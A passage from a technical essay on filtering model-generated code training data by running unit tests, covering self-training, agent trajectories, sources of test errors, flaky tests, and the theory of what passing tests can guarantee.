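Unchecked data added 14.0 points, so the model gained a lot from the format, the subject matter and whatever correct solutions the data contained. Checking the solutions added another 16.7 points. Both Codex datasets had the same number of pairs, and the unchecked one had more tokens, so quantity does not explain the difference. This is much stronger evidence for filtering than the Codex-S result, where several things changed at once.

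However, the filter changed more than correctness. It removed puzzles that Codex never solved, and longer puzzles were harder to solve, so the checked dataset contained shorter puzzles. Some of the 16.7 points could therefore come from easier puzzles and from choosing the shortest solutions. A cleaner comparison would use the same puzzles in both datasets and vary only whether the solutions were correct.

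The small models' results also support the filter. The 2.7-billion-parameter model improved even when trained on data from a model one-twentieth its size. Training on its own checked output helped it almost as much as training on unchecked output from the far more capable Codex.

Haluptzok and colleagues repeated the procedure once with the GPT-Neo models, using 25,000 pairs in the first round and a million in the second. Most of the gain still came from the first round, and they stopped after the second because of the cost.

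A correct solution to a puzzle can still be a poor training example. Haluptzok and colleagues read some of the generated puzzles and found unused inputs and checkers that did not test what they appeared to test. One puzzle required triangles with a perimeter of 5 but called that number `side`. They also warn that training only on puzzles would probably weaken a model's understanding of ordinary language. Their test set consists of puzzles too, so the results do not show how much the models would improve at writing functions from English descriptions.

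### Solutions from a stronger model

The sampler and the model in training do not have to be the same. If a teacher model with distribution $p_T$ writes the solutions, the training target becomes

$$q_T(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,p_T(y \mid x).$$

When a teacher model generates the solutions, the student can learn from ones it would almost never have found itself. The number of tasks with at least one solution that passes the tests then depends on the teacher's solve rate rather than the student's.

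In both experiments above, models learned more from a stronger model's solutions than from their own, so the familiar style of their own solutions evidently did not make up for solving fewer problems. The largest GPT-Neo model reached 38.2% when trained on Codex's data and 20.6% when trained on its own, with solutions checked in both cases. In mathematics, Singh and colleagues found that a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own self-training, probably because PaLM 2-L had solved more of the questions.

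A teacher model costs more to run, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use as a teacher. Self-training avoids both problems, but it only works if the model can already solve some of the tasks.

### From single functions to agent runs

Programmers usually look through a project, change several files, run the code and correct their mistakes, rather than write isolated functions. A coding *agent* is a model that works this way, by issuing commands and reading the results. Its demonstrations are runs, or *trajectories*, containing every command and every response from the computer. In the standard setting, the agent receives a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) and a copy of the project's repository. When it submits its changes, the project's tests determine whether the run counts as a success.

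Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built 2,438 such tasks from 11 Python repositories. Each task needed a working installation of the right version of the project, and preparing them took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. The average task has 761 tests. About ten fail on the original code and should pass after the change, and most of the others check that the rest of the project still works.

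"Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym" collected 491 successful runs from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on coding tasks and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on them. A typical run had 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. After fine-tuning, the share of issues the model resolved rose from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues, and from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 mostly simpler issues.

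So few demonstrations probably taught the model more about acting as an agent than about programming. Training reduced the share of SWE-bench Verified runs in which the model repeated the same action three times in a row from 29.4% to 23.8%. Pan and colleagues did not train a model on an equal number of unfiltered runs, so their result does not show how much of the benefit came from the filter and how much came simply from training on a competent agent's runs.

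In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) describe rejection sampling fine-tuning as a standard way to train agents. They worked with about 25,000 runs from *SWE-smith* (2025), which creates artificial bugs in real repositories and trains a student only on a strong model's successful runs. Keeping only the successful runs discards about 61% of the total. In their comparison, training without the failed runs raised the share of resolved issues from 28.5% to 30.9%.

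Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that every part of a demonstration is good when the demonstration is an agent's run rather than a short function. The tests check only the final state of the repository, but the training loss covers every action. A run that opens the wrong file, breaks something and later repairs it can still pass, and the student model then learns to imitate those mistakes. Slinko and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label individual steps, and it marked 4.1% of those in successful runs as harmful. The true share may well be higher, because Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps in 20 runs that people had labelled by hand.

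Developers can leave such steps in the run but exclude them from the loss, a technique called *masking*. The student still sees the error and learns from the correction that follows, without learning to make the error. *SWE-Lego* (2026) applies this to steps that produce an error message, such as a command with invalid arguments. It makes an exception for errors from reproducing a bug or running tests, because a good programmer causes those on purpose. Masking improved results by more than 2 points.

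### Self-training with agents

Self-training has given mixed results for agents. Pan and colleagues sampled six more runs per task from their fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, about 14,600 in total, of which 868 succeeded. They added the successful runs to the 491 from the stronger models and fine-tuned the base model again. Performance on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. They suggest that a better training algorithm or a stronger base model might help. Another possibility is that the model's own runs, which made up almost two-thirds of the data, came mainly from easy tasks and brought back its weaker habits.

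A second experiment used MoatlessTools, a more restrictive framework that guides the model through fixed stages. Pan and colleagues sampled 30 runs for each of 230 easier tasks and repeated the loop once. A 7-billion-parameter model improved on SWE-bench Lite from 7.0% to 9.0% and then to 10.0%. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 19.0% to 19.7% in the first round and did not change in the second.

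The easy-task problem appeared in this data. Keeping at most two successful runs per task, with a preference for shorter ones, did slightly better than keeping them all and made training faster. A lower cap left too little data, while higher caps skewed the set towards easy tasks.

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, had more success without a teacher. They ran Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 runs that passed, about 9% of the total. One pass of fine-tuning on these runs raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%.

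The model's main weakness had been badly formatted commands. Golubev and colleagues addressed this in training by masking the turns that caused formatting errors, so much of the gain may reflect better use of the tools. Pan and colleagues started their failed experiment from a model that had already learned the basic routine from stronger agents, so it had less room to improve in this way.

Golubev and colleagues then switched to online RL, with passing the tests as the main reward, and reached 39.0%. In each iteration they sampled ten new runs per task from the current model and compared each run's reward with the average for that task, so failures also affected training. The extra 18.5 points show that one round of filtering had left a lot of room for improvement. They are not an equal comparison of the two methods, because RL received many more samples and its second stage allowed longer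 runs.

### What model developers report

In technical reports from 2025 and 2026, execution filtering is one of several ways to select data, as with Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Qwen3-Coder-Next above. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, describe a 72-billion-parameter coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They first trained it to follow a fixed procedure of finding the relevant files and then editing them. They then fine-tuned it to act as an agent, using 5,016 SWE-smith runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after which it resolved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues at the first attempt.

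The same runs helped a well-prepared model much more. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-72B base model on them. With 100 runs, Kimi-Dev matched the best first-attempt score that the base model reached with all 5,016. Kimi-Dev had already been through RL and about 150 billion tokens of further training, mostly on GitHub issues and code changes. This supports the view that a small set of filtered demonstrations mainly draws out skills a model learned elsewhere.

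Unit tests played a larger role in Kimi-Dev's RL stage than in selecting its demonstrations. An earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on tasks from SWE-Gym and a similar collection. Both collections came with tests, but the description of this stage does not mention using them to filter the demonstrations. During RL, a proposed fix earned a reward only if it passed all the tests for its issue.

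For another part of the training data, Yang and colleagues used a check that doesn't require running code. They had a model work out which files an issue affected, and kept its reasoning only if the list exactly matched the files that the human programmer had changed. This produced about 10 billion tokens. The check can accept bad reasoning that happens to name the right files, and it can reject good reasoning, since changing different files might also have fixed the bug. But it works on any repository with a recorded fix, including the many for which nobody has built an environment that runs the code.

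## Where the tests come from and how they are run

A unit test needs an input and an expected output. A poorly chosen input lets wrong solutions pass, while a wrong expected output rejects correct solutions and accepts any wrong solution that makes the same mistake. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) therefore scores a test writer on how often its inputs make faulty code fail and how often its expected outputs are right.

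Test inputs are easy to produce, but expected outputs are harder because somebody has to know the correct answer. The usual sources of tests differ in who provides that answer.

| Source of the tests | Who decides the expected output | How wrong code passes | How correct code fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest organisers' hidden tests | The problem setter | The developer has only part of the suite | The setter made a mistake |
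| Examples in the problem statement | The problem setter | A few examples miss the special cases | The task allows several answers and the example shows one |
| New inputs run through a reference solution | The reference solution | The inputs miss special cases or are all small | The input breaks the task's rules, or the reference is wrong |
| Tests that a model writes from the statement | The model | The inputs are too easy, or code and tests share a misreading | The model got the answer wrong |
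| A repository's own tests | The project's developers | The tests cover only part of the reported problem | The tests demand details that the issue does not mention |

### Contest tests and their substitutes

Contest organisers write tests to catch the mistakes they expect, including programs that give correct answers too slowly. They occasionally get a test wrong, and *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an example from the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest. Contest tests are usually hidden, so developers of training data use whatever tests they can collect. The tests in APPS came from crawling websites, and its training problems have an average of 5.16 tests each, according to *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), though many have only one.

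The examples in a problem statement are always available, but filtering with them alone is lenient. CodeContests, a collection of more than 13,000 contest problems, has public tests that contestants can see, private tests, and generated tests whose outputs come from reference solutions. In *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 passed the public tests 61.9% of the time, the private tests 38.4%, the generated tests 44.3%, and all of them together 26.2%. Fewer than half of the solutions that passed the public tests therefore passed everything. Some of the others may have been correct, because the generated tests have faults.

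Those faults come largely from the inputs. CodeContests makes new inputs by *mutation*, which alters existing ones at random. For example, a task may be to list jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on. The problem statement rules out circular dependencies, but a random change can easily create one, leaving the input with no correct answer. The reference solution may still print something, and other solutions then fail the test unless they print the same thing. Wang and colleagues found that incorrect tests of this sort were one of the main causes of wrong verdicts in CodeContests.

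A language model can also write the test inputs directly. It can use the rules in the problem statement, although its inputs sometimes break them. It cannot write out very large inputs, such as a graph with a million vertices, and without these, slow programs pass the tests.

Taking the outputs from a reference solution removes one large source of error. In *GenX*, a model wrote complete tests for APPS problems, and the pipeline replaced the model's outputs with those the reference solution produced on the same inputs. This raised the average to 184 tests per problem. The correction mattered because only 24 to 34% of the input–output pairs that the fine-tuned models wrote for held-out problems agreed with the reference. These were small models from 2024, and a current model would do much better. The method works even when the model predicts the wrong outputs, but if the reference is faulty,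 the new tests repeat its mistakes, as traced tests do.

### A repository's own tests

To build training data for agents that work on GitHub issues, developers run the project's tests before and after the human programmer's fix and sort the tests into two groups. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass after the fix, so they check whether the issue is resolved. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times and check that nothing else has broken. In the SWE-Gym tasks, pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests.

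The programmer who fixed the issue often wrote the fail-to-pass tests too, and those tests can reflect choices that the issue left open. Suppose a user reports that a project's median function crashes with a confusing message on an empty list. The human fix raises a `ValueError`, and the new test checks for that exception. An agent that raises a different but equally clear error would fail. The tests can also miss mistakes, so an agent that handles the empty list but not an empty tuple would pass if no test covered the tuple.

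Pass-to-pass tests check behaviour that the project already had. They catch a fix that breaks other features, if those features have tests. They can also penalise a good fix if the issue asks for a change in behaviour that the human fix left in place, because an old test may still enforce that behaviour.

### When one model writes both the solution and the tests

Many tasks have neither a reference solution nor a project behind them, and a model has to write the tests. If the same model writes the solution, its mistakes may match. A model that thinks the median of an even-length list is the upper of the two middle numbers will write the faulty function and also this test:

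```python
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3
```

The wrong function passes the test, and a correct attempt by the same model would fail it, so here the filter is worse than no filter.

Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) built *OpenCodeInstruct*, a dataset of five million Python tasks in which one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote each solution and ten tests for it. Most solutions passed either all of their tests or none. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the full marks to *self-consistency bias*, a model's tendency to stick to an answer it has already given, and the zeros to incorrect tests or code that would not run, for example because it timed out. The pattern alone does not show how strong the bias was, since correct solutions with correct tests would also get full marks.

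Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests that models wrote before any code with tests they wrote after faulty code. To collect the faulty code, they had five models attempt each task in three benchmarks ten times. From the solutions that gave a wrong output on at least one benchmark test but failed no more than half, they kept the one that failed the fewest for each task. Tests written before any code caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no apparent difference.

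The gap of 11 points comes from letting the model see its own faulty code. Even when the tests were written first, they missed three-quarters of the faults. Possible causes include a shared misreading of the statement and inputs that never reach the fault. The selection also favoured subtle faults, so tests should catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports an even lower figure on a stricter count. When models saw buggy code, only 2.98% of their tests failed on it and passed on the fixed version.

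Using a different model to write the tests makes shared mistakes less likely, but the expected outputs can still be wrong. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama3.1-70B write tests for solutions by the much smaller Llama3.1-8B on HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. A single generated test accepted 11% of wrong solutions and rejected 35% of correct ones. Combining 100 tests by vote raised the first rate to 17% and lowered the second to 26%.

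Voting can still work when some tests are bad, but under the usual 100% pass threshold a single bad test can reject a correct solution. If two tests each reject 35% of correct solutions and their errors are independent, a correct solution fails at least one of them 58% of the time. In practice the errors probably cluster on harder tasks, so fewer correct solutions are lost overall, but more of the losses fall on tasks that already have few demonstrations.

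### An expert review of model-written tests

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI company Cohere, reports the most detailed human check of such a filter. The check covered 300 Python solutions from the researchers' own data pipeline, 200 that had passed their tests and 100 that had failed. By default, the pipeline used the model DeepSeek-V3 to write both solutions and tests. The model wrote the tests from the problem description alone and was instructed to write at least three, two of them on non-trivial inputs.

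Junior programming experts judged whether each set of tests was correct and complete. They then wrote further tests for edge cases and error handling, seeing only the problem description and the model's tests. Two senior experts reviewed this work and corrected or extended it. Finally, Gureja and colleagues ran every solution on the tests from the model, the junior experts and the senior experts.

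The reviewers judged 21% of the model's tests correct and complete, and 53.6% correct but incomplete. Missing cases were therefore a much more common defect than wrong answers, though roughly a quarter of the tests were not rated correct. The chart of these judgements leaves out 27 samples that the reviewers marked "unsure". The paper also gives an overall correct rate of 76.3%, slightly more than the sum of the two shares.

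To compare verdicts, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of solutions on which two sets of tests agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their verdicts were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.07 between the model's tests and the expert tests. Tests written by junior experts accepted 49% of the solutions that the model's tests had rejected.

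If the 49% also holds for the tests behind the kappa, the two numbers imply that only about 57% of the solutions that passed the model's tests also passed the experts' tests. On this estimate, a developer could infer very little about how a solution would do on the experts' tests from how it did on the model's.

The expert tests are also an imperfect standard. The experts looked for edge cases and error handling, and some of their tests may check for behaviour that the description left open, so good solutions would fail them. A solution that passes the junior experts' tests may still have a fault that those tests don't cover. Junior and senior tests agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77, but this was partly because the seniors started from the juniors' work.

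Wrong expected outputs do not explain the whole disagreement. When Gureja and colleagues looked only at samples whose model-written tests reviewers had verified as correct, kappa was still no higher than 0.09. The study covers only the simplest of the three ways they prompted for tests, and they fixed its mix of 200 passes and 100 failures in advance. It shows how weak a plain model-written suite can be, but its percentages should not be applied to pipelines with better tests.

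### Sandboxes, versions and limits

Whether a solution passes also depends on how the developer runs the tests. The table lists some solutions to the median task that pass under one setting and fail under another.

| Solution | Setting | Passes with | Fails with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, uses Python's `match` statement | Python version | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| Correct but slow: removes the smallest and largest numbers until one or two remain | Length of the longest tested list, with a one-second limit | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
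| Correct, returns 0.15000000000000002 for [0.1, 0.2] | Comparison with 0.15 | a tolerance of 0.000001 | exact equality |
| Wrong, returns 0.2 for [0.1, 0.2] | Comparison with 0.15 | a tolerance of 0.1 | a tolerance of 0.000001 |
| Wrong, fails one test in three | Pass threshold | 60% | 100% |

Developers run candidates in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment. It is often a container, which packages a program with the system files and libraries it needs. SandboxFusion, which Wang and colleagues released with their dataset, handles more than 20 programming languages. A fixed container makes verdicts repeatable, but it also fixes the versions of everything inside. The *GenX* experiments ran on Python 3.8, which cannot parse a program with a `match` statement because that statement was added in version 3.10. The operating system can also affect the verdict. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental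 Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) identified 28 tests that failed because of a change in the operating system, the browser or the version of Node.js, the program that ran the code.

Time and memory limits stop programs that would run forever or use up the machine's memory. Whether a timeout is a false negative depends on the specification. Contest tasks usually state a time limit and a maximum input size, so a program that is too slow is wrong. The median task has no speed requirement, so the slow solution in the table is correct and rejecting it is an error. Limits also catch few inefficient programs unless the tests include large inputs. *AutoCode* (2025) therefore constructs worst-case inputs that push inefficient programs over the time limit, as well as inputs that cause numerical overflow and loss of precision.

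The load on the machine can also change a verdict, since a program that normally takes 0.8 seconds may exceed a one-second limit when many others are running. Developers can reduce this effect by reserving resources for each run. One study of unreliable tests, *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026), limited the number of simultaneous containers and gave each at most two processors and 2 GB of memory.

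### Comparing outputs

The simplest comparison requires the output to match the expected output exactly. This can reject correct decimal answers, because computers store most decimals approximately. Python calculates (0.1 + 0.2)/2 as 0.15000000000000002, so a correct median function fails a test that expects exactly 0.15. Allowing a small difference solves the problem, but allowing too large a difference lets wrong answers pass. Programs that print their answers can also fail because "2" and "2.0" are the same number but different text.

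Some tasks have several valid answers. If job C depends on jobs A and B, the orders A-B-C and B-A-C are both correct. A test built from a reference solution contains only one of them, and an exact comparison rejects the other. For such tasks, contest organisers write a *checker*, also called a special judge, which tests whether an answer satisfies the rules. Wang and colleagues list three earlier training sets of contest problems, APPS, CodeContests and TACO, and none of them has custom checkers. Any problem in those sets that has several valid answers can therefore produce false negatives.

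A checker is also a program, so it can be wrong. *CodeHacker* (2026) evaluates tests on 2,000 contest problems, half of which need a checker, and refines the existing checkers because weak ones were giving false verdicts. Checkers can be especially hard to write for tasks that involve randomness. Ma, Zhang and colleagues used a model to remove such tasks from their data before generating tests.

### Flaky tests

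A *flaky test* can pass on one run and fail on the next, even though the code has not changed. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (2026) describes two common kinds. Order-dependent tests give different results depending on which tests ran before them, usually because an earlier test changed shared data. Timing-dependent tests fail when parallel tasks finish in an unexpected order or a result arrives late.

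Flakiness matters most for repository tasks, because their suites are large and one failure is enough to reject a run. Suppose that five tests in a suite each fail 2% of the time for no good reason. A correct fix then has a 10% chance of failing at least one. The developer could run the suite three times and accept a fix that passes once, which reduces the chance of a wrongful rejection to about 0.1%. But a fix with a real timing bug that shows up in half of all runs would then pass 87.5% of the time. (The figures are invented.)

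The alternative is to find the flaky tests in advance and remove them, but repeated runs are a poor way to do this. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, 100 plain re-runs exposed only 49 of 137 tests already known to be flaky. Shaker, a tool that puts the machine under stress to provoke failures, exposed 51. Together the two methods found 62. The experiment used different hardware from the machines on which the tests had originally proved flaky, and some of the tests may not be flaky on it. Developers who check a suite on one machine and then filter on another could therefore miss flaky tests.

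Tests written by coding agents may add to the problem. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found patterns associated with random or other unpredictable values in 5.2% of agent-written tests and 3.1% of human-written ones. It found patterns associated with risky file access in 4.4% of agent-written tests and 3.5% of human-written ones. These patterns are warning signs found by automated code analysis, not confirmed failures.

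### Limits on the number of tests

Running every test on every candidate can take a lot of compute. The part of *OpenCodeReasoning* with unit tests had about 445,000 solutions and an average of 192.7 generated tests per problem. If the solutions were spread evenly over the problems, a full run would take about 86 million executions. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues used at most 50 tests per problem, which reduces the total to about 22 million.

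A cap on the number of tests mostly lets through wrong solutions that fail only a few tests, such as those with an error on a single boundary case. Suppose a problem has 193 tests and the developer picks 50 of them at random. A solution that fails only one of the 193 will pass the smaller suite 74% of the time. One that fails five will pass 22% of the time, and one that fails 20 will almost never pass. If the developer instead takes the first 50 tests and the list begins with small inputs, slow solutions will pass as well.

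Capping the number of tests also makes it less likely that a bad test will reject a correct solution, which helps somewhat when the tests are unreliable. Wang and colleagues let users choose by offering versions of their dataset that average from 25 to 98 tests per problem. They suggest fewer tests for training, to save time, and more for evaluating a finished model.

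## What passing the tests guarantees

A solution that passes its tests gave the expected results on the tested inputs, in one environment and within the time and memory limits. The faulty median function, for example, returned 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 5 for [5]. The tests did not check what it returns for [1, 2, 3, 4] or any other list. Even on the tested inputs, the expected result may be wrong, and a flaky test may pass on one run and fail on the next.

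A developer who trains on the surviving solutions hopes they also work on untested inputs. Concluding that they do requires a further assumption about the program, the inputs or the candidates.

### Testing a black box

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) wrote that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying all $2^{54}$ possible pairs of inputs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to be right on all of them.

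The argument applies when the tester treats a mechanism as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing case for correctness has to take the program's internal structure into account. Execution filtering ignores that structure, so it needs no human reader but is subject to Dijkstra's limit. He also pointed out that small chances of error compound in large programs. If each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly $p^N$. With 100 components that are each 99% likely to be correct, that is about 37%.

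Functions with few possible inputs are an exception. As the newsletter post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, testing every input proves such a function correct. A function of three true-or-false values has eight inputs. Even testing Dijkstra's multiplier on every input would take only about seven months at a billion multiplications per second. The median task can't be tested this way, because a list can have any length.

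### When a finite suite would be enough

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem requires the test criterion, the rule for deciding which test sets count as thorough, to be reliable and valid. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, explain that a criterion is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program, and *valid* if, for every error in the program, at least one of those test sets reveals the error.

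Suppose a program passes a test set that satisfies a reliable and valid criterion, but still contains an error. Because the criterion is valid, some test set that satisfies it reveals the error. Because the criterion is reliable, the program must pass both test sets or fail both. It would therefore have failed the first one, which contradicts the assumption that it passed.

The faulty median function, which goes wrong only on even-length lists with two different middle numbers, illustrates both properties.

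| Criterion | Reliable for this function? | Valid for this function? |
|---|---|---|
| Two lists of odd length | yes, it passes every such set | no, none of the sets reveals the bug |
| Any two lists | no, it passes some sets and fails others | yes, some sets reveal the bug |
| At least one even-length list with different middle numbers | yes, it fails every such set | yes |

The last criterion has both properties, but a tester would choose it only if they already suspected the bug. It also works only for this mistake. If a function goes wrong only on lists of more than 1,000 numbers, some test sets that satisfy the criterion would reveal the bug and others would not.

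Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a test set reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program contains one. He proved that no procedure a computer could carry out produces a reliable test set for every program. According to Zhu and colleagues, research then shifted from ideal criteria to practical approximations.

A finite suite can still be enough if the tester knows something about the program in advance. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, use an idea that they trace to Budd and Angluin (1982). The tester may not have a correct program to compare with, but may be able to describe a set $\mathcal{A}$ of alternative programs that contains at least one correct one. A test set *T* is *adequate* for a program *P* if, for every program *Q* in $\mathcal{A}$,

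$$P(x) = Q(x) \text{ for all } x \in T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = Q \text{ on every input.}$$

If *P* passes an adequate suite with correct expected outputs, it agrees with a correct program on all the tests, so it must be correct on every input.

Suppose that a solution to the median task can only be one of four programs. A test on [4, 1, 2, 3] then settles which one it is:

| Program | Output for [4, 1, 2, 3] |
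|---|---|
| Correct median | 2.5 |
| Returns the upper middle number | 3 |
| Returns the lower middle number | 2 |
| Forgets to sort the list | 1.5 |

One test is enough here because the four outputs differ. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) shows that a finite number of tests is enough for any finite set of programs, and that the expected number is at most the logarithm of the number of programs. Squaring the number of programs therefore only doubles the bound.

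In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) found an infinite family of programs for which one test is also enough. These are small LISP programs that take a nested list apart and put the pieces back together, without conditions or repetition. If every element of the input is different, the output shows where each piece came from. A single such input distinguishes a program from every other program in the family, as long as neither does unnecessary work.

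For ordinary code, the right tests are hard to find. The procedure in Bergadano and Gunetti starts with no tests and looks for an alternative program that agrees with *P* on all the tests so far. It then searches for an input on which the two programs differ and adds it to the suite. If they never differ, it removes that program from the set of alternatives. It stops when no such alternative remains. However, no algorithm can decide for all pairs of programs whether they are equivalent, so the implementation has to stop searching after a time limit. Budd and colleagues proved that other automatic methods face the same problem, because a method that could always generate an adequate suite could also be used to decide equivalence, by running both programs on that suite.

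Budd and colleagues therefore concluded only that a program which passes is either correct or "pathological". They assumed that a competent programmer who understood the task had written the program, so any faulty version would be close to a correct one. This *competent programmer hypothesis* is plausible for the contest solutions in Codex-S, but much less so for a model's attempts at a hard task, since a model may misread the problem or write code that fits only the examples in the statement.

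Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) treat such hypotheses as the gap between passing the tests and being correct. They construct test sets that a program passes if and only if it is correct, provided that the stated hypotheses hold. For the median task, one hypothesis might be that a function that returns the right median for one even-length list with different middle numbers does so for all of them. A developer who trains on the demonstrations that pass relies on hypotheses like this one, even if nobody has written them down.

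### Random tests and the rule of three

Statistics offers a weaker guarantee that needs no knowledge of how the program works. Suppose that the developer draws *n* test inputs independently from the inputs that matter, such as the lists that users will actually pass to the function. Zhu and colleagues call this representative random testing. If the program fails on a share θ of those inputs, its chance of passing all *n* tests is $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for θ gives

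$$\theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. A program with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing everything, so the developer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence.

Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large *n*. Surgeons face the same question when an operation has not yet caused a particular complication, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to them for samples of more than 30 patients.

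| Random tests passed | Exact upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | above 100%, so useless |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 193 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The rows for 8, 50 and 193 tests correspond to suite sizes in HumanEval and OpenCodeReasoning, but the bounds would apply to those suites only if their test inputs were drawn at random.

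Even then, a program with a low failure rate can be incorrect. One that fails on one input in a thousand passes 50 random tests 95% of the time. The 95% confidence describes how often the method works, rather than the probability that a particular program has a low failure rate. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about which failure rates were likely before testing. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine such an assumption with the test results and information about the inputs. For instance, if every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before testing, the expected rate after 50 passes is 1/52, or about 1.9%.

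The tests in a typical filter do not meet the rule's assumption, because somebody chose them. A problem setter picks short examples that explain the task and adds special cases that contestants often get wrong. A model asked for tests, or for "edge cases", also chooses its inputs. Passing 50 of these tests does not show that the failure rate is below 6%. For example, the faulty median function will pass any number of tests if every list has an odd length. Near-copies of an input cause a similar problem, since they add little new information.

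Choosing tests by hand can also make a suite better at finding bugs. Suppose only 2% of users' lists have an even length, and the two middle numbers in those lists always differ. Fifty lists sampled at random from users would miss the faulty median function 36% of the time, while a single test on [1, 2, 3, 4] would catch it. However, passing hand-picked tests does not put a bound on a function's failure rate.

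If the expected outputs come from a faulty reference solution, the rule bounds only how often the program disagrees with the reference.

### Choosing the survivors from many candidates

The rule of three applies to a single program that the developer selected before testing it. In rejection sampling, a model may write 100 candidates, and the developer keeps whichever ones pass. With that many candidates, there is a much higher chance that at least one bad program passes.

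Suppose that each of 100 candidates fails on 10% of inputs, independently of the others. Each candidate has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 random tests, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 40%. A developer who applied the rule of three to a candidate that passed would wrongly conclude that its failure rate was below 6%.

A wider bound covers all the survivors at once. A candidate with a failure rate above ε passes *n* random tests with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With *m* candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad passes is at most *m* times as large:

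$$m\,e^{-\varepsilon n} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon = \frac{\ln(m/0.05)}{n}.$$

With 100 candidates and 50 tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that *every* survivor fails on at most about 15% of inputs. Bringing that bound back to 6% takes 127 tests, so a hundred times as many candidates require only about two and a half times as many tests. The calculation holds even if the candidates' failures are related.

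This bound covers one task. For a dataset of 10,000 tasks with 100 candidates each, *m* is a million, so a guarantee covering every surviving demonstration would allow failure rates of up to 34% with 50 tests per task.

The candidates must also exist before the developer draws the tests, or at least not depend on them. A pipeline such as UnitCoder breaks this condition when it gives a model the error messages and lets it revise the code. Self-training loops also break it, though less obviously. Singh and colleagues draw tasks from the same training set in every round, so from the second round onwards the candidates come from a model trained on solutions that passed those tests. The developer would have to draw new tests each round to restore the guarantee.

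### How many of the survivors are correct

For a training set, a developer may care less about a bound on every survivor than about the share of survivors that are correct. That share is one minus the share of wrong survivors from the first section. With *c* for the share of candidates that are correct, *a* for the chance that a wrong one passes and *b* now for the chance that a correct one *passes*, correct survivors make up *cb* of all candidates and wrong ones (1 − *c*)*a*, so

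$$P = \frac{cb}{cb + (1-c)\,a}.$$

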